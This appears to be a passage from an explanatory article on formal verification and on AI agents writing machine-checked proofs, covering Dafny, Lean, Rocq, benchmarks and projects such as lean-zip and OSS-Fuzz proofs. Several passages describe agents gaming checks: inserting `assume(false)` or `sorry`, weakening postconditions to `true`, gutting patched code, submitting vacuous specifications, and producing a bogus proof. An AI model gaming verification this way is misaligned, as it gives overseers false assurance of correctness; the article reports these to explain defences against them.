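Formal verification removes the doubt that tests and reviews leave about unexamined cases, provided the specification covers those cases. In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver does most of the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or an agent writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Model checkers, such as the one for the design language TLA+, explore the states of a design rather than analyze code.

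### The specification of `largest`

Dafny keeps the specification, the program and the hints for the proof together. The function that returns the largest element of a list looks like this:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
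    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|xs|` is the length of the list. The `requires` line is the precondition that callers must pass a non-empty list. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than the result. This is the same rule as in the property-based test, but Dafny has to prove it for every non-empty list.

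The `invariant` lines are hints for the proof, and callers can ignore them. A loop invariant is a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof needs one because the loop may run any number of times, and nobody can check every possible list length separately.

### Why the program is right

Write n for the length of the list. The invariant says that i lies between 1 and n, that `best` is in the list, and that none of the first i elements exceeds `best`. The proof has three steps:

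1. The invariant holds at the start. The precondition guarantees that n is at least 1, so `xs[0]` exists and i = 1 is within range. The only element examined so far is `xs[0]`, which equals `best`.
2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. If `xs[i]` exceeds `best`, it becomes the new `best`. It is in the list, and it exceeds the old `best`, which was at least as large as every earlier element. If `xs[i]` does not exceed `best`, then `best` stays the same and is still large enough. Either way, none of the first i + 1 elements exceeds `best`, so the invariant holds again once i goes up by one.
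3. The invariant gives the result at the end. The loop stops when i ≥ n, and the invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n. The invariant now covers the whole list, which gives both postconditions.

The loop also has to stop, and it does, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop ends when n − i reaches zero.

Each of the three faults planted in `largest` earlier breaks a different step of the proof. Starting `best` at 0 breaks the first step, because 0 may not be in the list. Reversing the comparison breaks the second. Skipping the last element breaks the third, because the loop can stop at i = n − 1, when the invariant doesn't cover the last element. The two example tests missed two of these faults, but none of the faulty programs can be proved to meet the specification.

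### How a solver checks the annotations

Dafny turns the annotated program into formulas called verification conditions. If I(i, b) stands for the invariant with `best` equal to b, the main conditions for `Largest` are:

n ≥ 1 ⟹ I(1, xs[0])

I(i, b) ∧ i < n ∧ xs[i] > b ⟹ I(i + 1, xs[i])

I(i, b) ∧ i < n ∧ xs[i] ≤ b ⟹ I(i + 1, b)

I(i, b) ∧ i ≥ n ⟹ b ∈ xs ∧ ∀j < n: xs[j] ≤ b

The loop is gone, leaving only a few conditions in logic and arithmetic. Dafny passes each one to a solver, usually Z3, which searches for values that would make it false. If the solver proves that none exist, the condition holds for every list. Dafny also adds other conditions, such as that `xs[i]` never reads beyond the end of the list.

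The solver may also fail to reach an answer even when the program is correct. If the last `invariant` line were missing, `Largest` would still work, but Dafny could not prove the second postcondition, because after a loop Dafny can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop has stopped.

Verus works in much the same way for Rust, but it must also account for the limits of machine arithmetic. For *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) built one small data structure with both tools. It stores a set of numbers as single bits in 64-bit words, so d possible members need d/64 words, rounded up. The usual formula, (d + 63)/64, worked in Lean, where whole numbers have no upper limit. A proof about such numbers would not have revealed that the addition overflows in Rust if d is less than 63 below the largest value the machine can store. Verus rules out overflow, so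 Crichton had to write the formula differently.

Crichton also had to add markers to guide how the solver applied a "for all" statement. Even with hints, these proofs can be fragile. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, warns that they often break when the solver is updated or someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. De Moura created Z3 and Lean, so he has a stake in Lean, but also long experience with the solver's weaknesses.

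### Explicit proofs and the kernel

In Lean, `largest` can take the first element and the rest of the list separately, which excludes the empty list without a precondition:

```lean
def largest (best : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => best
  | x :: rest => largest (if x > best then x else best) rest

theorem largest_correct (first : Int) (rest : List Int) :
    largest first rest ∈ first :: rest ∧
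    ∀ x ∈ first :: rest, x ≤ largest first rest := by
  sorry
```

The first three lines are the program. `[]` is an empty list, `x :: rest` is a list that begins with x, and the function works through the list by calling itself on what remains. The theorem's two claims are the same as Dafny's postconditions. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for an unwritten proof.

The proof uses induction on the length of `rest`. If `rest` is empty, the result is `first`, and both claims are obvious. Otherwise `rest` begins with some x, and the function continues with the larger of `first` and x. The induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for the shorter remaining list, whatever value the function carries into it. The result is therefore at least as large as `first`, x and everything after them, and it is one of those elements. The induction hypothesis serves the same purpose here as the loop invariant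 did in Dafny.

Lean users usually write proofs with commands called tactics, such as one that starts an induction. After each tactic, Lean displays the known facts and any remaining goals. In the case where x exceeds `first`, the known facts include `first < x` and `x ≤ largest x rest`, and one remaining goal is `first ≤ largest x rest`. The user can easily see that the next step is to combine the two inequalities. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the complete proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Rocq, formerly called Coq, works similarly.

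Lean can automate much of this too. According to the Lean project (2026), its `grind` tactic uses techniques from modern solvers but produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check. Dafny users normally have to rely on the solver's answer, so a mistake in the solver could let a false claim through. With `grind`, such a mistake would produce a faulty proof, which the kernel would reject. The project also reports that Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary tests.

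### Model checking a design

Some faults depend on the order of events more than on any one line of code. For example, a payment service might charge twice when a retry reaches two copies at once. To check a design for such faults, someone describes it as a set of states and permitted steps, and writes a condition that must hold in every state. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state, takes every permitted step, and checks the condition in each new state. It stops when a state breaks the condition or no new states remain.

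Suppose copies A and B of the payment service each receive a request with the same key. Each copy looks up the key and, if it finds nothing, records a transaction. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one copy finishes before the other begins, which leaves one transaction. In the other four, both copies look up the key before either records a transaction, so the customer pays twice. The model checker returns one of these four orders as a trace, such as: A looks up, B looks up, A records, B records. An agent can use the trace to repair the design, for instance by having the database refuse a second record with the same user and key, so that all six orders leave one transaction.

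With three copies there are 90 possible orders, and with five there are 113,400. Model checkers save work by recognising states they have already reached, but the number of states still grows fast. People therefore usually check a small version of the design, such as one with three copies and two keys. Passing that check does not prove that the design is correct with four copies.

A correct design also doesn't guarantee a correct program. Crichton notes that TLA+ can model Raft, a protocol that keeps a group of servers in agreement, but cannot check that a Rust version of Raft follows the model. De Moura describes a tool, Veil, that avoids the limit on size because it can produce a full proof for any number of servers when a condition holds. When a condition fails, Veil returns a trace. While verifying the Rabia protocol, Veil's developers found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification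 that two other tools had missed.

### Propose, check, read the error, repair

Agents write proofs in much the same loop that they use for tests. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their procedure is typical:

1. The model proposes a program and a proof, leaving the specification as it is.
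2. A script searches the proposal for known ways to bypass the checker.
3. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the file.
4. If the script or the checker rejects it, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If an agent leaves the last `invariant` line out of `Largest`, Dafny reports that it could not prove the second postcondition, and the agent adds the line. If the agent instead writes the comparison the wrong way round, Dafny reports that the loop may not preserve the invariant. These errors identify the step of the proof that failed, whereas a test would report a failing input.

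Finding the right invariant is often the hardest part. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. It takes digits off the end of one variable, `cur`, and appends them to another, `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The specification is a simple program that reverses digits using numbers of unlimited size. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the invariant that neither variable is negative and that applying the specification's steps to the current pair would give the expected answer. For 123, that answer is 321 at every stage. Opus finished the proof in about two minutes and three official checks, adding about 150 lines of Lean. The invariant closely matched one in a reference proof that the agent had never seen.

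A failed proof can mean that the program is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or only that the agent hasn't found the right argument. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* by Fang and Xiong (2026) describes a system in which, after several failed repairs, the agent compares the theorem and the program with the original requirement and rewrites whichever deviates. It then starts the proof again from scratch. If that fails too, it gives a person the goal it could not prove and its last attempt. The agents that Serbanuta and colleagues used could also return a theorem they judged false, with their reasons.

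### Why nobody has to trust the prover

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a model or a random search. If every step follows the rules, the proof is valid even if the agent guessed, misunderstood its own argument or hid how it found the proof. Checking a proof also takes much less computation than finding one. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that one kernel checks Lean's entire mathematical library, more than 270,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds.

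Proof also guards against programs that store answers to visible tests, as the C compiler in the study by Zhao and colleagues did. A version of `largest` that stored answers for a million lists and returned 0 for the rest would pass tests on those lists, but nobody could prove that it satisfies the theorem.

The agent could still change what the kernel checks. In the experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, a script checked for bypasses, including replacing a postcondition with `true`, which every program satisfies, and adding `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier assume a false statement. Anything follows from a false statement, so the verifier then accepts whatever comes next. In Lean, `sorry` has a similar effect.

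Serbanuta and colleagues let the agent write only the proof. The theorem and the translated program must match the originals byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry`. Their system then rechecks every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. With such precautions, whoever delegates the work has to trust the statement, the kernel and the surrounding tools, but not the agent. Kernels can still have bugs, and a proved statement can be too weak to be useful.

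### What the lean-zip theorem guarantees

The lean-zip project shows both how strong a proof can be and how little its statement may cover. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. De Moura reports that Claude needed little human guidance and had no special training in proving theorems.

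The main theorem says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Lean gives a newer version with an explicit limit on the size of the output. For all data d, every compression level ℓ and every limit m:

size(d) ≤ m ⟹ decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = d

The first version covered only data smaller than one gibibyte because of how Claude had built the proof. Both versions cover every possible file within their limits, which no set of tests could do.

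The theorem does not cover the size of the compressed data. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, the theorem would still be true, but the program would be useless. The specification also cannot require the output to always be smaller than the input. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened every n-bit string would give two of them the same output and could not recover both. Compression works because typical data has patterns, so people measure it on typical data.

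Speed has to be measured separately. Lorica describes how agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after every change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Because the proof ruled out silent data loss, the agents could try risky changes and use the benchmark to see which were worth keeping.

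Fuzzing later found bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed all theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that an agent would not assume the code was correct. The agent then ran more than 105 million generated inputs through it and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. However, a 156-byte archive with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program, because the archive reader, which no theorem covered, tried to reserve that much memory. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When asked for an enormous block of memory, the runtime added 24 to the size, the sum overflowed, and it reserved only about 23 bytes.

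The main theorem could not have prevented the crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A decompressor also has to open files from untrusted sources, so it needs a separate specification for damaged or malicious input.

### How often agents succeed

Bursuc and colleagues published the largest benchmark of this kind in September 2025, with 12,504 formal specifications. They removed defective tasks and tested nine models on the rest, with five attempts for most tasks. The table also shows results for VERINA, an earlier set of 189 programming problems in Lean. The researchers translated most of these problems into the other two languages.

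| Tasks, 2025 models | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Main benchmark, solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| VERINA, solved by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |

At least one model solved 8.1% of CLEVER, another set of 161 Lean problems. The models usually wrote a plausible program and got stuck on the proof. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the poor results in Lean partly to training focused on mathematics instead of programs and partly to the set-up. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goal after every step, but the models saw it at most five times per task. Some of the successes were also easy. In a sample the researchers inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

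Scores were even lower on harder problems in May 2026. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in Rust with Verus on 1,006 programming competition problems with expert-checked specifications. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, wrote a correct program from the description for 97.51% of the problems. When given a program and its specification, it wrote an accepted proof for only 13.82%. It produced a correct specification, program and proof from the description alone for 6.76%.

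Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic translated the specifications and programs of VeriContest into Lean, along with a few extra problems, which gave 1,325 theorems. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them, in about 35 hours with three agents working in parallel. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress because the set-ups differ. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, with no chance to read error messages. Opus 5.5 worked in Lean, had up to 40 official checks per theorem, and could run Lean on drafts any number of times. Still, the models have clearly improved. When the researchers reran the original Verus task with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one.

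Smaller models can also do much of this work. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at four of its five effort settings, for as little as $0.48 each. In another run, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146. Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179, and the recorded cost of the run was $643.

These proofs are about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so they depend on the translation being right. The researchers ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases from 105 of the problems, and every output matched that of the original Rust program. The problems are short and self-contained. Xie and colleagues excluded any that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures, because Verus supports only part of Rust.

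Fang and Xiong tried something closer to a real project, an interpreter that reads instructions for RISC-V processors and imitates their effects. Claude Opus 4.7 planned the program, wrote it in Rocq, stated its properties and proved them, all within 30 minutes and without human help. A tool then translated the 1,859 lines of Rocq into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unproved lines for input and output.

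One of the 47 instructions jumps to a new address and stores the old position so the program can return there. It stores the position in a register, one of the processor's 32 small storage slots. The agent proved that the instruction calculates the right address and stores the right position. It also proved that memory and all the other registers stay the same, a requirement that is easy to forget and hard to test. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests, and 98.2 million fuzzing inputs caused no crashes.

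The agent had not finished the same task in Dafny after 30 minutes. The solver kept timing out without indicating what was wrong, so the agent tried one change after another. Rocq showed the agent the exact remaining goal. This is a plausible reason to prefer a proof assistant, but Fang and Xiong ran each version once, and the agents of 2025 did far better in Dafny than in Lean. The RISC-V agent also wrote the properties it proved, and the guarantee assumes that the translation to C++ is correct.

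Larger projects now use the same methods. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, the lowest-level language programmers normally use. Its developers report Lean proofs for six types of processor, showing that the code matches the specified algorithms and that its running time does not reveal secrets. The Lean project reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days with Claude's help, instead of an estimated five to six months. The result is 39,000 lines long. Claude repaired proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to work out the new proof strategies.

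## Tests and proofs tried on the same software

Most of the proofs described so far concern programs that agents wrote or translated in order to verify them. A fair comparison with testing needs software that people already use and have tested heavily, such as the open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes continuously. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

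### Turning a fuzz harness into a theorem

Developers who use OSS-Fuzz have already written a fuzz harness for their library, so the project used the harnesses as specifications. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also inserts checks, so that invalid memory accesses and other operations that C leaves undefined crash the program instead of silently corrupting data.
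2. A tool combines the program's machine code with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

An agent could make the theorem easy to prove by patching the program until it does almost nothing. The system therefore penalises patches, gives credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for auditing. Where Claude patched a library, the proof covers the patched version, so people who run the original still have the bug.

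Let x be the input and e everything that the model leaves to the operating system, such as where it places the program in memory. The theorem is then:

∀x, e: size(x) < 64 MB ⟹ run(x, e) ends normally

"Ends normally" rules out invalid memory accesses, failed assertions and endless loops. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and anyone who wants a higher one can regenerate the theorem and redo the proof.

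The guarantee holds for single-threaded programs that are statically linked, meaning the library is built into the program instead of loaded when it starts. Multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware can still cause problems, as the Russian news site OpenNET points out in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read them, but they use a lot of computing, and Lim and colleagues list token use among the main things to reduce.

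### What years of fuzzing had missed

The project found hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that could let the program write past the memory set aside for its data. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because large ones take longer to run, so more hours of the same fuzzing would probably not have found these bugs. The 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't cover inputs the fuzzer never generates, but a proof has to cover them.

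Bugs that appear only on large inputs can survive for years. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues recall in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that Java's binary search had one for nearly a decade. It found the middle of a range by adding the two end indices and halving the sum. The sum overflowed on arrays of about a billion elements, and no test used arrays that large.

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule out logic bugs such as a double charge, but some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs from the original, then proving that it never fails also proves that no data is lost.

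The project also tried fuller specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also describes an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust and proved with Verus to follow a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. No proof could have replaced this test, because the standard interpreter has no formal specification to compare with.

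### One reading is not every reading

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, accept that the proofs are valid but object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, but other programs may call the same functions in a different order or with different values.

Their example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The read function should never return more bytes than remain. By mistake, it limits each read to the stream's total length instead. Two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream go like this:

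| | Position before | Bytes remaining | Limit in the faulty code | Bytes read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 to 39 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 64 | 40 to 79, the last 16 of them outside the stream |

The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the total length equals the number of bytes remaining, so the code works and the theorem is true for every input. But a program that reads twice still gets 16 bytes of memory that don't belong to the stream.

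Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness", which treats its input as a list of commands. In the example, one byte selects open, read or close, and the next gives a length. The harness skips a read when no stream is open, closes the current stream before opening another, and never requests more bytes than its buffer can hold. Any failure therefore comes from the library, not from incorrect calls to it. "Open 64 bytes, read 40, read 40" is now one of the inputs, so any attempt to prove the theorem encounters the bug.

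To find out which orders of calls are legal, an agent reads the library's code and documentation and writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for reading is:

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "always", X means "from the next step", and "¬read W open" means that no read happens until an open does, which may be never. The formula forbids reading before the first open and between a close and the next open. A second agent writes the harness, and a final step checks that the two agree.

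The team built verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size. On average, the original fuzz harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions, and the verification harnesses called 89.3%. For cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These figures understate what the fuzz harnesses miss, because they count only which functions appear in a harness, and a fuzz harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

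The researchers published the new harnesses as challenges and have not proved them. A proof would need an invariant that holds after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the length. A correct read preserves it by moving the position by at most the number of bytes remaining, whereas the faulty second read moves the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes. Real libraries need invariants that describe whole data structures in memory. Even without proofs, the harnesses are useful for ordinary fuzzing, which has already found new bugs, though Lim and colleagues do not say how many.

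The paper describes a proof about a verification harness as a proof about every well-behaved program that uses the library, but its example harness doesn't cover all such programs. The harness stores the length of a stream in one byte, so no stream can exceed 255 bytes, and the proof would miss a bug that needs tens of megabytes. It also never has two streams open at once, which the paper elsewhere treats as legal. Someone therefore has to read a harness as critically as any other specification.

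### Closer to the computers people use

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the RISC-V programs used a simpler C library called musl. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a Lean proof about a run of an x86 program built with glibc, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began the work in mid-September and published it on October 30.

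The extra difficulty is considerable because a simple program executes around ten times as many different instructions before its own code starts as it would on RISC-V with musl. To compare two strings, glibc used a routine of 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

The theorem assumes one particular model of processor and a kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, so a program that always crashed there could satisfy the theorem, though a single successful run would rule that out. The proof covers only a single thread and static linking, and it is a research preview about a few programs, far fewer than 123 libraries.

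Models of processors can be wrong. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers and Claude Code verified xv6, a small operating system, down to its compiled instructions. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of RISC-V that the proof relied on. The researchers had to plan the proof in detail, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of the paper.

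Fuzzing a proved program can expose such errors. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks safety proofs attached to code before the Linux kernel runs it. Its developers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to BCF's checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, but some inputs made BCF's checker perform undefined operations. Keel's theorem covered every input, but it assumed that the compiled C code would behave as the formal model predicts. The fuzzing tested that assumption. The fuzzing of lean-zip reported on kirancodes.me tested a similar assumption and found the fault in Lean's runtime.

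### Is it the proof that finds the bugs?

Claude read a great deal of code while working on the OSS-Fuzz proofs. An agent that reviewed the same libraries without writing proofs might have found many of the same bugs, and the project's comparison with years of fuzzing doesn't show whether it would have.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a small comparison. The company's blockchain, Monad, accepts transactions before it has finished processing earlier ones. An account could therefore be empty by the time its fee is due, which would halt the chain. To prevent this, Monad reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The team proved in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, and later tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 would find known faults.

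| Fault | How the team found it | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The design protected only the sender's reserve, but a transaction can also empty another account | Proving the design | Missed it when reviewing the design, but found a different real fault |
| A planned option to change the size of the reserve took effect at the wrong time | Proving the design | Found it by review |
| The program relied on a balance that another transaction could change at the same time | A machine on the test network crashed | Missed it in review, and found it when given a formal specification and asked for a counterexample |
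| The C++ code used a pointer into one array to read the next, which C++ does not allow | Proving the code | Missed it, even when asked to look for errors of this kind |

The crash happened because the program did not match the design, which the team had already proved. The team says a proof about the C++ code would have caught the fault.

The same fault also shows how much the result depends on what the agent is asked to do. Claude at first produced a bogus proof when it was given the formal specification and asked to sketch one. When asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, it found the bug. Category Labs now writes the theorem, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again. It requests a proof only after that, because an agent may otherwise spend days trying to prove something false.

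Category Labs says it ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The choice of faults also favours proof, since the team had found three of the four through proof. Models are also improving at plain review. Claude Opus 4.6 had missed the timing fault in review and found it only while attempting a proof. Still, the trials suggest that a precise statement helps a model find bugs even if nobody finishes the proof.

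Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the fixes but argue that such a run does not yet show that the code is correct.

When two methods search the same program, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many bugs remain. Category Labs borrows the formula from biologists who count frogs in a pond by catching, marking and releasing some, then catching more. If one method finds n₁ bugs, the other finds n₂, and m are the same, the total is about:

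N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If fuzzing finds 20 bugs and a proof attempt finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50 bugs. Of these, 38 have been found and 12 have not. This assumes that the two methods find bugs independently. If both tend to find the easy bugs, they overlap more and the estimate is too low.

### Bugs that the projects' own tests accepted

Amrollahi and colleagues took six bugs from SWE-bench that developers had merged and later fixed, two each from the Python libraries SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy. The faulty code had passed the project's tests in every case. For each bug, they rewrote the relevant logic in Lean, with a specification based on the bug report. They showed that the fixed version satisfies the specification and the faulty version does not.

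One SymPy function lists the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. If s is the sequence and p a rearrangement, the specification is:

accept(s, p) ⟹ pᵢ ≠ sᵢ for every position i

The faulty code compared p with a sorted copy of s instead of with s itself. If s is already sorted, this makes no difference. But for s = [1, 0], the sorted copy is [0, 1], so the code accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of itself.

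The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines. But the comparison is unfair to tests, because the researchers wrote each specification after they knew about the bug. A single test on [1, 0] written at that point would also have caught it. The specification also covers all other sequences, but it is incomplete, because a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy it. The six cases come from about twenty attempts, and some of the other attempts relied on simplifications that did not fit the rest of the project.

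### When the tests pass and no proof appears

The same researchers measured how often a model can prove its own code correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote Lean programs for the 189 problems in VERINA and the 153 in another benchmark, VeriBench. If a program compiled and passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to prove that the program violates the specification on some input.

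| Result | VERINA, Opus 4.6 | VERINA, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

The models reached no verdict on 74% to 80% of the VERINA programs that passed the tests, and on 98% of those in VeriBench. Amrollahi and colleagues use this to argue that benchmarks should require proofs, but they concede that most of these programs are probably correct. The figures therefore reflect the models' ability to write proofs more than the quality of the tests. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, as Opus 5.5's results on the VeriContest theorems show, so repeating the study would probably leave far fewer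 programs undecided.

On VeriBench, the tests rejected about half of the programs that compiled, before anyone attempted a proof. That is a good reason to run the tests first even when the goal is a proof. If no attempt then produces a proof, the program has the same evidence as any other program that passed its tests, and its record should list it as tested and unproved.

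## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A successful proof shows that a formal statement follows from a set of definitions. Tolmach and Klaus name two questions that no proof checker can settle: whether the formal model matches the program people will run, and whether the specification matches what those people want.

The first question matters whenever someone translates a program into another language to reason about it. If Claude reads a TypeScript program and describes it in Lean, the description may leave out an error path, and a proof about the description will not reveal the omission. The problem is much smaller in Dafny and Verus, which check the annotated code itself. The second question matters with every tool. A specification is faithful if it means the same as the informal requirement. It is vacuous if proving it shows nothing useful, either because it is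 too weak or because its assumptions can never hold. Many specifications are neither faithful nor vacuous and rule out only some wrong programs.

### A verified program that always returns 0

Suppose an agent has to write the specification of `Largest` as well as the code, and submits this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(xs: seq<int>, best: int) {
  best >= 0
}

method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
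  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(xs, best)
{
  best := 0;
}
```

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification whose predicate, or named condition, holds for any result that isn't negative. Dafny accepts the file as verified, even though the program returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

This specification is too weak, because it accepts 0 where the answer is 7. It is also too strong, because it rejects −1 for the list [−3, −1], so nobody could prove that the correct version of `Largest` satisfies it. An agent that started with the correct program would get a postcondition error, which it could remove by replacing the whole loop with `best := 0`.

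### Three levels of "verified"

To find out how much a high verification rate means, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, ten times per problem, and counted successes at three levels.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
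|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline's design explains most of the drop. The example in its prompt has no postcondition, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny therefore proved properties such as termination, but no general claim about the program's answer. Most of the programs were still correct, but verification had little to do with that, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests.

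The last row comes from a quick check that looks only for a name, and Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing name does not make a specification vacuous. The full specification of `Largest` would fail this check because both of its postconditions are written inside the method, while `MaxCorrect` would pass. The 5.3% figure is more informative, because a program with no postcondition has no proved claim about its result.

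The researchers' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the name check. For Rust, it counts a program as fully verified only if every component has a proof. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. These failures could come from poor specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or faulty tests, and the study does not separate these causes.

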